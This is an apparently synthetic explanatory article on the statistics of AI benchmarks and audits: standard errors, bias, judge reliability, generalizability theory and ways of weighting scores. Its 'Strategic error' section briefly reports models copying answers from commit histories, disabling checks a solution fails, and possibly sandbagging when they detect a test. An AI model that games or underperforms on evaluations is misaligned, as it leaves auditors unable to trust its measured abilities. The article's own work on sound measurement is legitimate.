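# Weighting AI Benchmark Results by Reliability and Choosing Informative Probes in Model Audits

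## What a benchmark score measures and how it can be wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The headline score is usually the share of items that the model passed. A short program can mark items that have one correct answer. For essays, advice or refusals, evaluators often use a second language model, called the judge.

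In an audit, by contrast, an auditor who may not trust the model or its developer examines that one model to answer a specific question, such as whether it will help a user break into a computer network. The auditor can use benchmark items, but can also stage a scenario, plant a file for the model to find, or ask the same question in several ways. Each of these inputs or scenarios is called a probe.

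In an invented example, with invented numbers, an evaluator must decide by Friday whether a model may run with access to a company's servers. She has four results: 71% on a public coding benchmark, 50% on a private set of 100 security tasks, 88% on a refusal test that a judge marked, and 93% on a safety test that the developer chose, ran and reported. She can do perhaps 200 more runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, expects outside evaluators to be short of resources. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises them to weigh statistical power against cost when choosing how many items to use and how many trials, or single attempts, to give the model on each.

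The evaluator has to decide how much each result should count towards her verdict and what to test next. Both decisions depend on how each of the four figures could be wrong, and by how much. A plain average would be a poor way to weight the figures because it treats them as equally trustworthy and as measures of the same thing.

### The parts of a score

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities with tests, has long treated an observed score as a true score plus random error. The error averages zero and has no connection with the true score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that nearly all benchmark reporting relies on this model without stating it, and that AI systems break its main assumption. A language model's score also moves with the wording of the item, with settings such as the sampling temperature (how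 much randomness goes into the choice of each word), and with the surrounding context, and these shifts need not cancel out. Jo and Wilson give each its own term. Gathered into one, they turn the score into

$$X = T + B + E$$

where $X$ is the observed score, $T$ the true level, $B$ the bias and $E$ a random error that averages zero. The evaluator sees only $X$.

A model's true level depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The size of the error depends on which accuracy is being estimated. If a model gives the same answers on every run, one run of 100 tasks determines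 its benchmark accuracy on those tasks exactly, but its generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the model might have scored differently on another 100 tasks. The evaluator with servers to protect wants to know generalized accuracy, and the error calculations below are for that quantity.

### Random error

Her 50% on the security tasks makes the arithmetic easy. Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. The mean is 0.5, so every item lies 0.5 away from it, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25. Averaging over $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$, which gives 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the level it estimates: 0.05, or 5 percentage points. For any pass-or-fail benchmark with pass rate $p$, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

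$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Here that means roughly 40% to 60%, a range wide enough to hold both a mediocre model and a fairly good one. Since $n$ sits under a square root, four times as many items only halve the error. She would need 400 tasks for a standard error of 2.5 points and 2,500 tasks for 1 point.

Many leaderboard gaps look small by this measure. If two models both score near 50% on separate samples of 2,500 items, each score has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 95% margin for the difference is about 2.8 points, so a two-point lead falls inside it. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, also warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

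Miller's invented comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how sampling error can make a count of benchmark wins misleading. Dreadnought wins on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 points in Python coding and 2.7 in multilingual arithmetic, while Galleon wins by 2.5 in mathematics. But the coding benchmark has only 164 items. Even when Miller compares the models item by item, which usually makes the estimate more precise, the interval around the coding gap runs from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 in Galleon's. The interval around the arithmetic gap also includes zero. Only Galleon's lead, measured on 5,000 mathematics problems, has an interval that excludes zero, running from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

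The 2,500 items in that example's arithmetic benchmark are 250 questions in many translations, and a model that fails a question in French will probably fail it in German too. The formula above assumes that items are independent. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from real models, the standard error on this benchmark rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and on a reading test with many questions per passage it tripled.

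Repeating the same tasks also reduces the standard error less than adding new ones. The variance of 0.25 comes partly from which tasks were drawn and partly from the model's luck on each attempt. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, so the draw of tasks contributes 1/12 to the variance and luck contributes 1/6. Repeating the same 100 tasks endlessly would remove only the luck, which would lower the standard error from 5 points to about 2.9, and lowering it further would require new tasks.

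### Systematic error

Miller advises against reducing noise in a model's answers by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always give its most likely answer. Suppose that on a set of true-or-false items the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always passes the items it previously got right more than half the time and always fails the rest, so its expected score rises to 75%. This removes the run-to-run noise but introduces an 8-point bias, at least for anyone who plans to use the model at its ordinary temperature.

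Faulty items cause a more common bias. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict and others are too vague or misleading. A task that is too strict will reject the same correct solution every time. Having experts write the items only partly prevents such faults. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records an update that addressed errors in 42% of them.

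An invented case shows why a longer test does not cure this. A model's true level is 60%, but one item in ten has a wrong answer key, and nothing the model writes ever matches a wrong key. Its expected score is then 54%, a bias of −6 points. The average squared error of a score splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-T)^2] = B^2 + \mathrm{Var}(E)$$

With 100 items the parts are 36 and about 25, and the typical error (the square root of their sum) is 7.8 points. With 10,000 items the random part nearly vanishes, but the typical error falls only to 6.0 points. The 95% interval now runs from 53% to 55% and excludes the true value. A weighting rule based only on standard errors would therefore give the long, faulty test almost all the weight.

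Bias can also push scores upward. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its items or their answers have entered models' training data, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. An evaluator who followed that advice may have replaced a test that overstated models' ability with one that understated it, so a drop between the two scores would be little evidence of any change in the models.

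Judges have their own biases. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on the use of AI systems as measuring tools in research, warns that their errors are unlikely to behave like classical random error. The training data and network design can bias the measurements, and this in turn biases whatever the researcher estimates from them. One known example is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in a pair. Asking the same judge again does not remove such a bias. The International Network advises checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

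Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on what the evaluator varies. Jo and Wilson use wording as an example. If the evaluator drew a new phrasing of each question at random for every run, the effects of phrasing could average out, provided they centre on zero. A benchmark normally gives each question a single hand-written phrasing, so every rerun repeats the same effects. The evaluator can turn part of a bias into random error and average it away by varying its cause, but only if she has thought of that cause.

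### Strategic error

Unlike the faults described so far, such as a wrong answer key, strategic error can get worse when the evaluator decides to rely on a benchmark. A model or its developer produces it in response to the evaluation, by intent or by selection, so its size depends on how she tests and which results she gives weight to.

SWE-Bench Pro is a likely example. The Decoder reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes, instead of solving the tasks. The copying did not require a plan to deceive, and removing the histories from the test would have prevented it. The International Network lists other shortcuts, including searching for answers online and disabling the checks that a solution fails. It also warns that a model may behave differently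 when cues in the input suggest a test, which could allow sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

Developers can respond to the weights themselves. Suppose an evaluator combines two benchmarks, giving the more dependable one a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and publishes the rule. A developer has time to tune the model for only one of them, which would add 5 points on that benchmark without improving general ability. Tuning for the first raises the combined score by 4 points and tuning for the second raises it by 1, so the developer tunes for the first. If the evaluator notices and swaps the weights, tuning for the second becomes the better choice. In the score model, $B$ therefore depends on the evaluator's choices instead of being constant, so an estimate of it from last year's tests may not hold under this year's rule.

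Test answers in a model's training data can inflate its score. The error is systematic if the answers were included accidentally in a bulk download of the web, and strategic if a developer added them to raise the score. An evaluator usually can't tell which from one inflated score, but the remedies differ. A stable bias is worth correcting for, whereas a correction that a developer can foresee encourages the developer to find a way around it.

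### Reliability and validity

Reliability, in the sense that classical test theory gives it, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out. With only random error present,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the true levels of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the test has a standard error of 5, reliability is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. Give the same test to models whose true levels differ by only half as much and it drops to 0.5. (People also call an AI system reliable when it does its job without failing. That is a property of the system, and a dependable test can show that a system is undependable.)

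The reliability formula has no term for bias. A bias that shifts every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the variance, so it doesn't affect reliability. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly consistent but wrong. A bias that differs between models is worse for the evaluator. If one model has seen the test answers and the others have not, its advantage recurs on every run, and a calculation based on repeated runs will count it as a real difference between models.

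Validity concerns whether a score measures what the evaluator thinks it measures. Suppose the judge behind her 88% counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. A model that apologises and then gives the forbidden instructions would pass. She would get 88% if she ran the test again, and the judge would give each answer the same grade every time. The test would also produce a stable ranking of a dozen models, based on how often they open with an apology. It would be almost perfectly reliable but have poor validity as a test of refusal.

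A score with no reliability can't be valid, because a score that changes at random from run to run carries no information about the model. High reliability is therefore necessary for trusting a score, but not sufficient. Reliability is also far easier to estimate than validity, since it only takes repeated runs. Validity needs evidence from outside the test because a capability is what social scientists call a construct, something that can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct, and they should agree more closely with those than with measures of different constructs. Her refusal test would fail both checks if its scores matched a count of apologies more closely than they matched human reviewers' verdicts on the same answers.

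Benchmark builders often leave that work undone. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, found that the key concepts behind benchmarks are often not clearly defined or not soundly translated into tasks. An evaluator who uses such a benchmark can quickly calculate its standard error from the formula above, but to find out whether it tests what it is meant to test, she has to read the items and check a sample of the marking by hand. These checks draw on the same budget as her 200 remaining runs.

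## Measuring how reliable a score is

Before the evaluator uses her remaining 200 runs, she needs to know how much of the 5-point standard error on her security tasks comes from the choice of tasks and how much comes from random variation between runs of the same task. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from run-to-run variation.

### Splitting the random error in two

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Let $A$ be the mark, 1 or 0, that a model earns on one attempt at item $x$, and let $\epsilon$ stand for the random choices behind that attempt. Then

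$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The left side is the total variance of a single mark. On the right, the data variance comes first and measures how much the model's chance of passing differs from item to item. The prediction variance follows and measures how much the mark changes when the model attempts the same item again, averaged over all items. If the model attempts each of $N$ items $K$ times, the standard error of its average score is

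$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{pred}}/K}{N}}$$

Suppose the evaluator uses 100 runs to attempt every security task a second time, and the model passes 35 tasks both times, fails 35 both times and gets different results on the other 30. When a model has a chance $p$ of passing a task, two attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the prediction variance for that task. The disagreement rate here is 0.30, so the estimated prediction variance is half that, or 0.15. The total variance at a 50% pass rate is 0.25, which leaves 0.10 for the data variance. Her standard error is now 4.2 points, and endless repeats would bring it down to 3.2.

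Luck over two attempts spreads out the tasks' observed pass rates, so the variance of those rates is higher than the data variance. Here each task has an observed rate of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the variance is 0.175. If she used that figure as the data variance, she would conclude that the choice of tasks was the larger source of error when it is the smaller. Wang's correction subtracts the average variance within a task, divided by $K-1$. That quotient is 0.075 here, which leaves a data variance of 0.1. The correction matters most when a study has many items and few attempts. In a test on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang drew five answers per problem and estimated the noise in comparisons between models. Without the correction, the relative error was still about 70% with 2,000 resampled problems.

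The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on settings such as sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature may therefore make reruns agree more closely without giving a more precise estimate of performance on the wider universe of tasks.

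### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, a hard set pulls both scores down together, and the difference between them moves less than either score. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}[A-B] = \mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[B] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,B]$$

A paired analysis subtracts the covariance between the two models' scores, while an unpaired analysis leaves it out, as if the models had been tested on different items. The covariance comes only from the items' shared difficulty, because random variation in one model's attempts is independent of the other's. Pairing therefore reduces only data noise, and averaging over repeated attempts reduces only prediction noise.

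Wang works through the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that pass about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

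(The top row shows 12 points because the standard error was rounded up to 6; without rounding, it would be 11.) Either method alone reduces the detectable difference by a third, and using both reduces it by at least two thirds without adding any problems to the benchmark.

The gain from averaging is large because paired data noise is usually small. In results from many benchmarks and models, Wang found that it was typically smaller than the prediction noise, especially when the two models were closely related. Wang suggests that the same items are hard for models trained on similar data with similar methods. In one example, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. The paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold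 of 1.96, and averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

An evaluator who has only published scores can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models near 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, compared with 7 for an unpaired comparison. The rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and it fits less well when models are close to guessing. Wang also didn't account for the grouping of related items, which tripled one of Miller's standard errors.

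Averaging also makes the score a measure of the expected result of a single attempt, which may be the wrong thing to measure. Wang imagines an erratic model that has a 10% chance of passing each item, and a consistent model that always passes half the items and always fails the rest, so their averages are 10% and 50%. But if someone can check each answer and keep trying, the erratic model eventually passes every item, while the consistent one still passes only half. An attacker can often tell whether a break-in has worked, so on security tasks the average over single attempts could understate the danger.

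### Adding judges to the calculation

The judge that marked the refusal test is another source of error in the evaluator's 88%. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in 1972, extends the split of variance to any number of sources. The evaluator runs a pilot in which every system (a model together with its prompt) answers every item, and several judges each mark every answer more than once. She estimates how much variance each source contributes, then calculates how reliable a larger study would be with different numbers of items, judges and repeats.

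*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies the theory to benchmarks that a language model grades. Five components matter when comparing systems.

| Component | What it captures | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_s^2$ | Real differences between systems | Nothing; this is the signal |
| $\sigma_{si}^2$ | Systems doing unusually well or badly on particular items | More items |
| $\sigma_{sj}^2$ | Judges favouring particular systems | More judges |
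| $\sigma_{sij}^2$ | A judge's odd treatment of one system on one item | More items or judges |
| $\sigma_e^2$ | A judge's changes of mind when it marks again | More items, judges or repeats |

With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ repeats, the error variance of a system's average score and the reliability coefficient are

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \frac{1}{n_i n_j}\left(\sigma_{sij}^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_r}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\delta^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

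This is the reliability from classical test theory, with the error split into parts. It is equivalent to a signal-to-noise ratio, since if $r = \sigma_s^2/\sigma_\delta^2$, the reliability is $r/(1+r)$.

The evaluator estimates the components by comparing how much averages vary with how much they would vary from noise alone. In a hypothetical pilot with one judge, ten models' average scores on 50 items have a variance of 100 squared points. The evaluator subtracts each model's average and each item's average from the individual marks. The variation that remains would by itself give a 50-item average a variance of 40. Real differences between the models account for the other 60 of the 100, so the reliability is 0.6. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives the general method, which sets each observed spread equal to its expected value and solves for the components.

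Repeats are necessary because one run can't distinguish a judge's usual assessment of an answer from an occasional error. Each repeat must also be a new judgment. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first byte-identical because the service relaying the requests had returned stored replies. An evaluator who missed this would have wrongly concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

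### The ceiling under a single judge

In the error formula, the system-by-judge term $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$ does not contain the number of items. Set $n_j = 1$ and let $n_i$ grow without limit. Every other term shrinks to zero, and the reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

If the only judge favors one system's style, adding more items will not remove that bias, because it persists across items. Only using a different judge can expose it.

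Anand measured the ceiling with 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations), nine judges and three repeats, all marked on a scale from 0 to 5. One of the four item sets was a sample from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions, and its ceiling with the nine judges was 0.600. The convention in testing is to ask for at least 0.8. The variance components for MT-Bench, two of them inferred from the reliabilities that Anand reports, give these approximate values with one run of each judge:

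| Items | Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 30 | Unlimited | 0.82 |

Two judges scoring 30 items make 60 judgments and give a slightly more reliable score than one judge who makes 300. Items and judges enter the formula in the same way, although Anand concludes that the gains from adding items level off and the gains from adding judges do not. The term $\sigma_{si}^2/n_i$ does not depend on the number of judges, so with 30 items reliability cannot exceed 0.82, however many judges are added. The best designs in Anand's calculations use a single run and increase both items and judges as the budget grows: 30 items and 4 judges for 120 judgments, 60 and 6 for 360, and 108 and 10 for 1,080.

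The ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator uses. Anand's nine included a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate of another judge that ran through a different provider. With only the six current-generation judges, the MT-Bench ceiling rises to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 on 30 items falls from 25 to 5. The other three item sets then exceed 0.8 with one judge, given enough items. Anand considers the six a fairer panel because nobody would choose the other three for real work. Since the choice of judges can change MT-Bench's reliability by 0.2, a reported reliability is incomplete without their names.

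Reliability also depends on which systems are compared and on the marking instructions. More than half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from using different prompts with the same model. When Anand counted only differences between the models themselves, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. On matched material, replacing Anand's general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 on 30 items from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per judgment.

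An evaluator can avoid some of this dependence by calculating the smallest difference the test can detect, $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$. For MT-Bench with 30 items and one of the nine judges, it is 0.63 points on the five-point scale. Anand recovered 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers and converted them to that scale. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were too small for the test to detect. The detectable difference can also be estimated much more precisely than reliability because it leaves out $\sigma_s^2$. Anand had only 42 systems from which to estimate $\sigma_s^2$, but tens of thousands of judgments from which to estimate the error components. The uncertainty was about 7% either way for the detectable difference and more than 100% for $\sigma_s^2$.

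### Asking which answer is better

The ceiling rose to 0.986, close to the maximum of 1, when Anand asked the judges to choose between two answers instead of marking one. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 items, twice and in both orders of presentation. The ceiling is based on the 11 systems with complete data and has a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The judges mostly agreed about which systems beat the baseline more often, even when they disagreed about what mark an answer deserved.

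A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who shows answers in only one order could mistake the effect of that order for a real improvement. The advantage also varied between systems, up to 25 points, so no single correction would work for all of them. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results balances out the advantage.

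Even with balanced orders, a test with one judge and 30 items could detect only differences of at least 19 points. The reliability was high (0.986) because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and a coarse test can rank systems that far apart. An evaluator choosing between two systems with similar win rates would learn little from that figure.

A panel of judges can give consistent scores that are wrong. Anand tested this on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Using human judges would not have made the scores more consistent, because the experts' ratings of the systems differed from one another more than the language models' ratings did.

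### Error from judges and wording in a single score

A strict judge lowers every system's score, so strictness cancels out when an evaluator compares systems. But when she compares one model's score of 88% with a fixed standard, the error also includes the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the items, which the formula for comparisons leaves out.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates this fuller error. In one test, three judges labeled 141 answers as safe or unsafe. The answers came from four models responding to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but it affected some judges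 differently from others, which added 12.4%.

Standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety test and in a second test on political ideology. The underestimate gets worse as the sample grows. Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts in the study. The additional comparisons narrowed the interval around that one judge's opinion but did not reduce the noise from the judge and the prompt, which a developer could still tune to.

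Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the baseline cost of one prompt and one judge. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work, though the findings reflect poorly on tests that rely on one judge.

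On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between items were the largest source of variance, and prompt wording accounted for only 2.7%. That low figure depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because of which many replies ran on and were cut off. Marking those replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%.

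Published intervals often cover only part of this error. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on 89 command-line tasks. Its leaderboard calculates intervals from reruns of the same tasks, so they include only prediction noise. These intervals overlap for all but four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the error from the choice of tasks and from the harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

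### When the coefficient is itself uncertain

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether one overall safety score could serve for models in different scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that wraps a model, for example to give it tools or divide its work. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. The reliability of the overall score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

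Most of the individual percentages were based on hundreds of answers, so the low estimate does not mean they were noisy. The largest component of variance, at about 59%, was the interaction between model and benchmark, so a model's standing depended heavily on which kind of safety the benchmark tested. A scaffold could also raise one model's score and lower another's. One that splits each question into sub-questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of resistance to flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging such results hides information an auditor needs about the specific model she is testing.

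The interval is wide because the calculation used only five models. Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid results on one benchmark. Reliability depends on how much models truly differ, and five models give a poor estimate of that however many questions each one answers. The estimate also depended on choices about the data. It was 0.58 without the flattery benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 before Gringras removed faulty records.

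Suppose an evaluator uses this coefficient to weight a model's overall safety score, where the model scores 90%, its group averages 70%, and deployment requires at least 80%. She multiplies the model's 20-point lead by the coefficient and adds the result to the group average. With a coefficient of 0.251, her estimate is 75%, and the model fails. With 0.879, it is 87.6%, and the model passes. With zero, she ignores the model's own results and gives every model in the group 70%. The data are compatible with all three coefficients, so whether the model passes would depend on which one she chose.

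Adding more benchmarks would improve reliability slowly. Gringras projects a reliability of 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds, based on the same five models. Gringras recommends reporting a separate safety rate for each benchmark and scaffold instead of an overall score.

The evaluator with servers to protect could not calculate a reliability coefficient from her own results, because she is testing only one model and the coefficient depends on differences between models. She would have to borrow a coefficient from a study of other models and other judges, and repeat her decision with the values at both ends of its interval. She can calculate standard errors from her own runs. A second judge on the refusal test would give her a first look at the error those runs leave out. If she kept the answers, the second judge could score them without using any of her 200 remaining runs.

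## Combining several benchmarks by weight

In another invented example, the evaluator has two results for the same skill. A model passes 70% of about 525 public security tasks and 60% of 150 private ones. The formula for pass-or-fail tests gives standard errors of 2 and 4 percentage points. She wants one estimate of how often the model would pass tasks of this kind.

### Weighting by precision

Let $x_1$ be the public score, $x_2$ the private score, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors. She gives the public score a weight $w$ and the private score the rest:

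$$\hat{T} = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$$

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is $w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes the variance smallest:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2} = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Inverse-variance weighting gives each score a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, and it works for any number of scores. Here the variances are 4 for the public score and 16 for the private score, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 68 with a standard error of 1.8. A plain average would give 65 with a standard error of 2.2, which is worse than using the public score alone, with its standard error of 2.

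The weighted result is close to the 67.8% pass rate that pooling all 675 tasks into one test would give, because a score's variance is inversely proportional to the number of tasks.

The rule assumes that both scores estimate the same quantity on the same scale, with independent errors and no bias. These two scores give some reason to doubt these assumptions. They differ by 10 points, and the difference has a standard error of 4.5. If all the assumptions held, a gap that large would occur only about once in 40 times.

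### Allowing for bias

Public tasks can leak into training data, so the evaluator suspects that the 70% is off by more than sampling error. She doesn't know by how much. If she treats the bias as an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, its variance of 25 adds to the sampling variance of 4. The weight of the public score becomes

$$w = \frac{16}{(4+25)+16} \approx 0.36$$

and the combined estimate drops to about 63.6, with a standard error of 3.2. The 10-point gap is no longer surprising either.

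Adding more public tasks would barely raise the public test's weight. Even with unlimited tasks, the bias variance of 25 would remain and limit the weight to 16/41, or about 0.39, so a long but contaminated test no longer dominates the combined result.

The figure of 5 points is the weak part of the calculation. She could estimate it by writing new versions of some public tasks, running several models on both versions and measuring how much the gap between the two scores varies from model to model. If models score 4 points higher on the public versions on average, she should first subtract 4 from the public score and use the bias variance only for the uncertainty that remains. A rough estimate may be enough to tell her which score to trust more, because the private score deserves more weight than the public one if the standard deviation of the bias exceeds 3.5 points.

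### Errors that move together

Now set the bias aside and suppose that both sets draw their tasks from the same handful of software projects. If the model happens to know those projects well, both scores come out too high. With $c$ for the covariance of the two errors, the best weight for the public score is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - c}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c}$$

A correlation of 0.5 makes the covariance $0.5 \times 2 \times 4 = 4$. The public score's weight is then 12/12, or 1, so the private score gets a weight of zero and the estimate is 70. With these numbers, the private score's error amounts to the public score's error plus unrelated noise, so the private score can't improve the estimate.

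At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the private score a weight of −0.33, and the estimate rises to 73.3, higher than either score. This happens because whatever the two sets share affects the private score more strongly, so a private score that is 10 points lower suggests that the shared cause lowered both. But this conclusion depends entirely on the correlation, which she would have to estimate from other models, usually only a few, so it is safer to set negative weights to zero.

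Changing the weights cannot reduce a bias that affects both scores equally. For example, her test software might cut off long answers, which would lower both scores by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two scores could then agree perfectly and both be wrong. Because the weights add up to 1, every weighted average of the scores contains the whole bias. The best weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, but the standard error of the result rises from 1.8 to 5.3 points.

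### Pulling a noisy score towards the average

An evaluator usually has some idea of how a model will do before she tests it. Say that comparable models average 50 on these security tasks and that their true levels have a standard deviation of 8. Before any testing, her best guess for a new model is therefore 50, give or take 8. She can treat that guess, the prior, as one more estimate and combine it with the score by inverse variance:

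$$\hat{T} = \mu + R\,(x-\mu), \qquad R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group average, $\tau$ the spread of true levels within the group, $\sigma$ the standard error of the score and $R$ the score's reliability. Statisticians call the method shrinkage because it moves a score toward the average. The private score of 60 has a reliability of 64/80, or 0.8, so the estimate is 58. If the model had passed 9 of 15 tasks instead of 90 of 150, the standard error would be 12.6, the reliability 0.29 and the estimate 52.9. The earlier calculation with Gringras's coefficient used the same rule.

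Shrinkage corrects for luck. The model at the top of a noisy leaderboard is probably good but probably also lucky, so its score will tend to fall on a second test. Averaged across a group of models, shrunken estimates have a smaller squared error than raw scores.

An auditor may care more about one unusual model than about the average error across a group. If a model is far better at breaking into networks than its peers, shrinkage will make it look more ordinary than it is, and the fewer tasks the auditor runs, the stronger the effect. The choice of group also matters, because last year's models make a poor prior for a new model that outperforms all of them. For a dangerous capability, it seems wiser to report the raw score and its interval next to the shrunken estimate.

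### Benchmarks that separate models

A benchmark can also deserve little weight because it gives every model nearly the same score. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to spot such benchmarks with little compute. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which uses small language models to decide how to train its large ones. The study covers 30 benchmarks and 375 models according to its abstract, or 465 models according to its introduction.

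They define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved near the end of training), divided by the average of those scores. Suppose the models score between 30% and 45%, with an average of 37.5%, and one model's last checkpoints have the same average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The signal is then 0.4, the noise is about 0.027, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 15.

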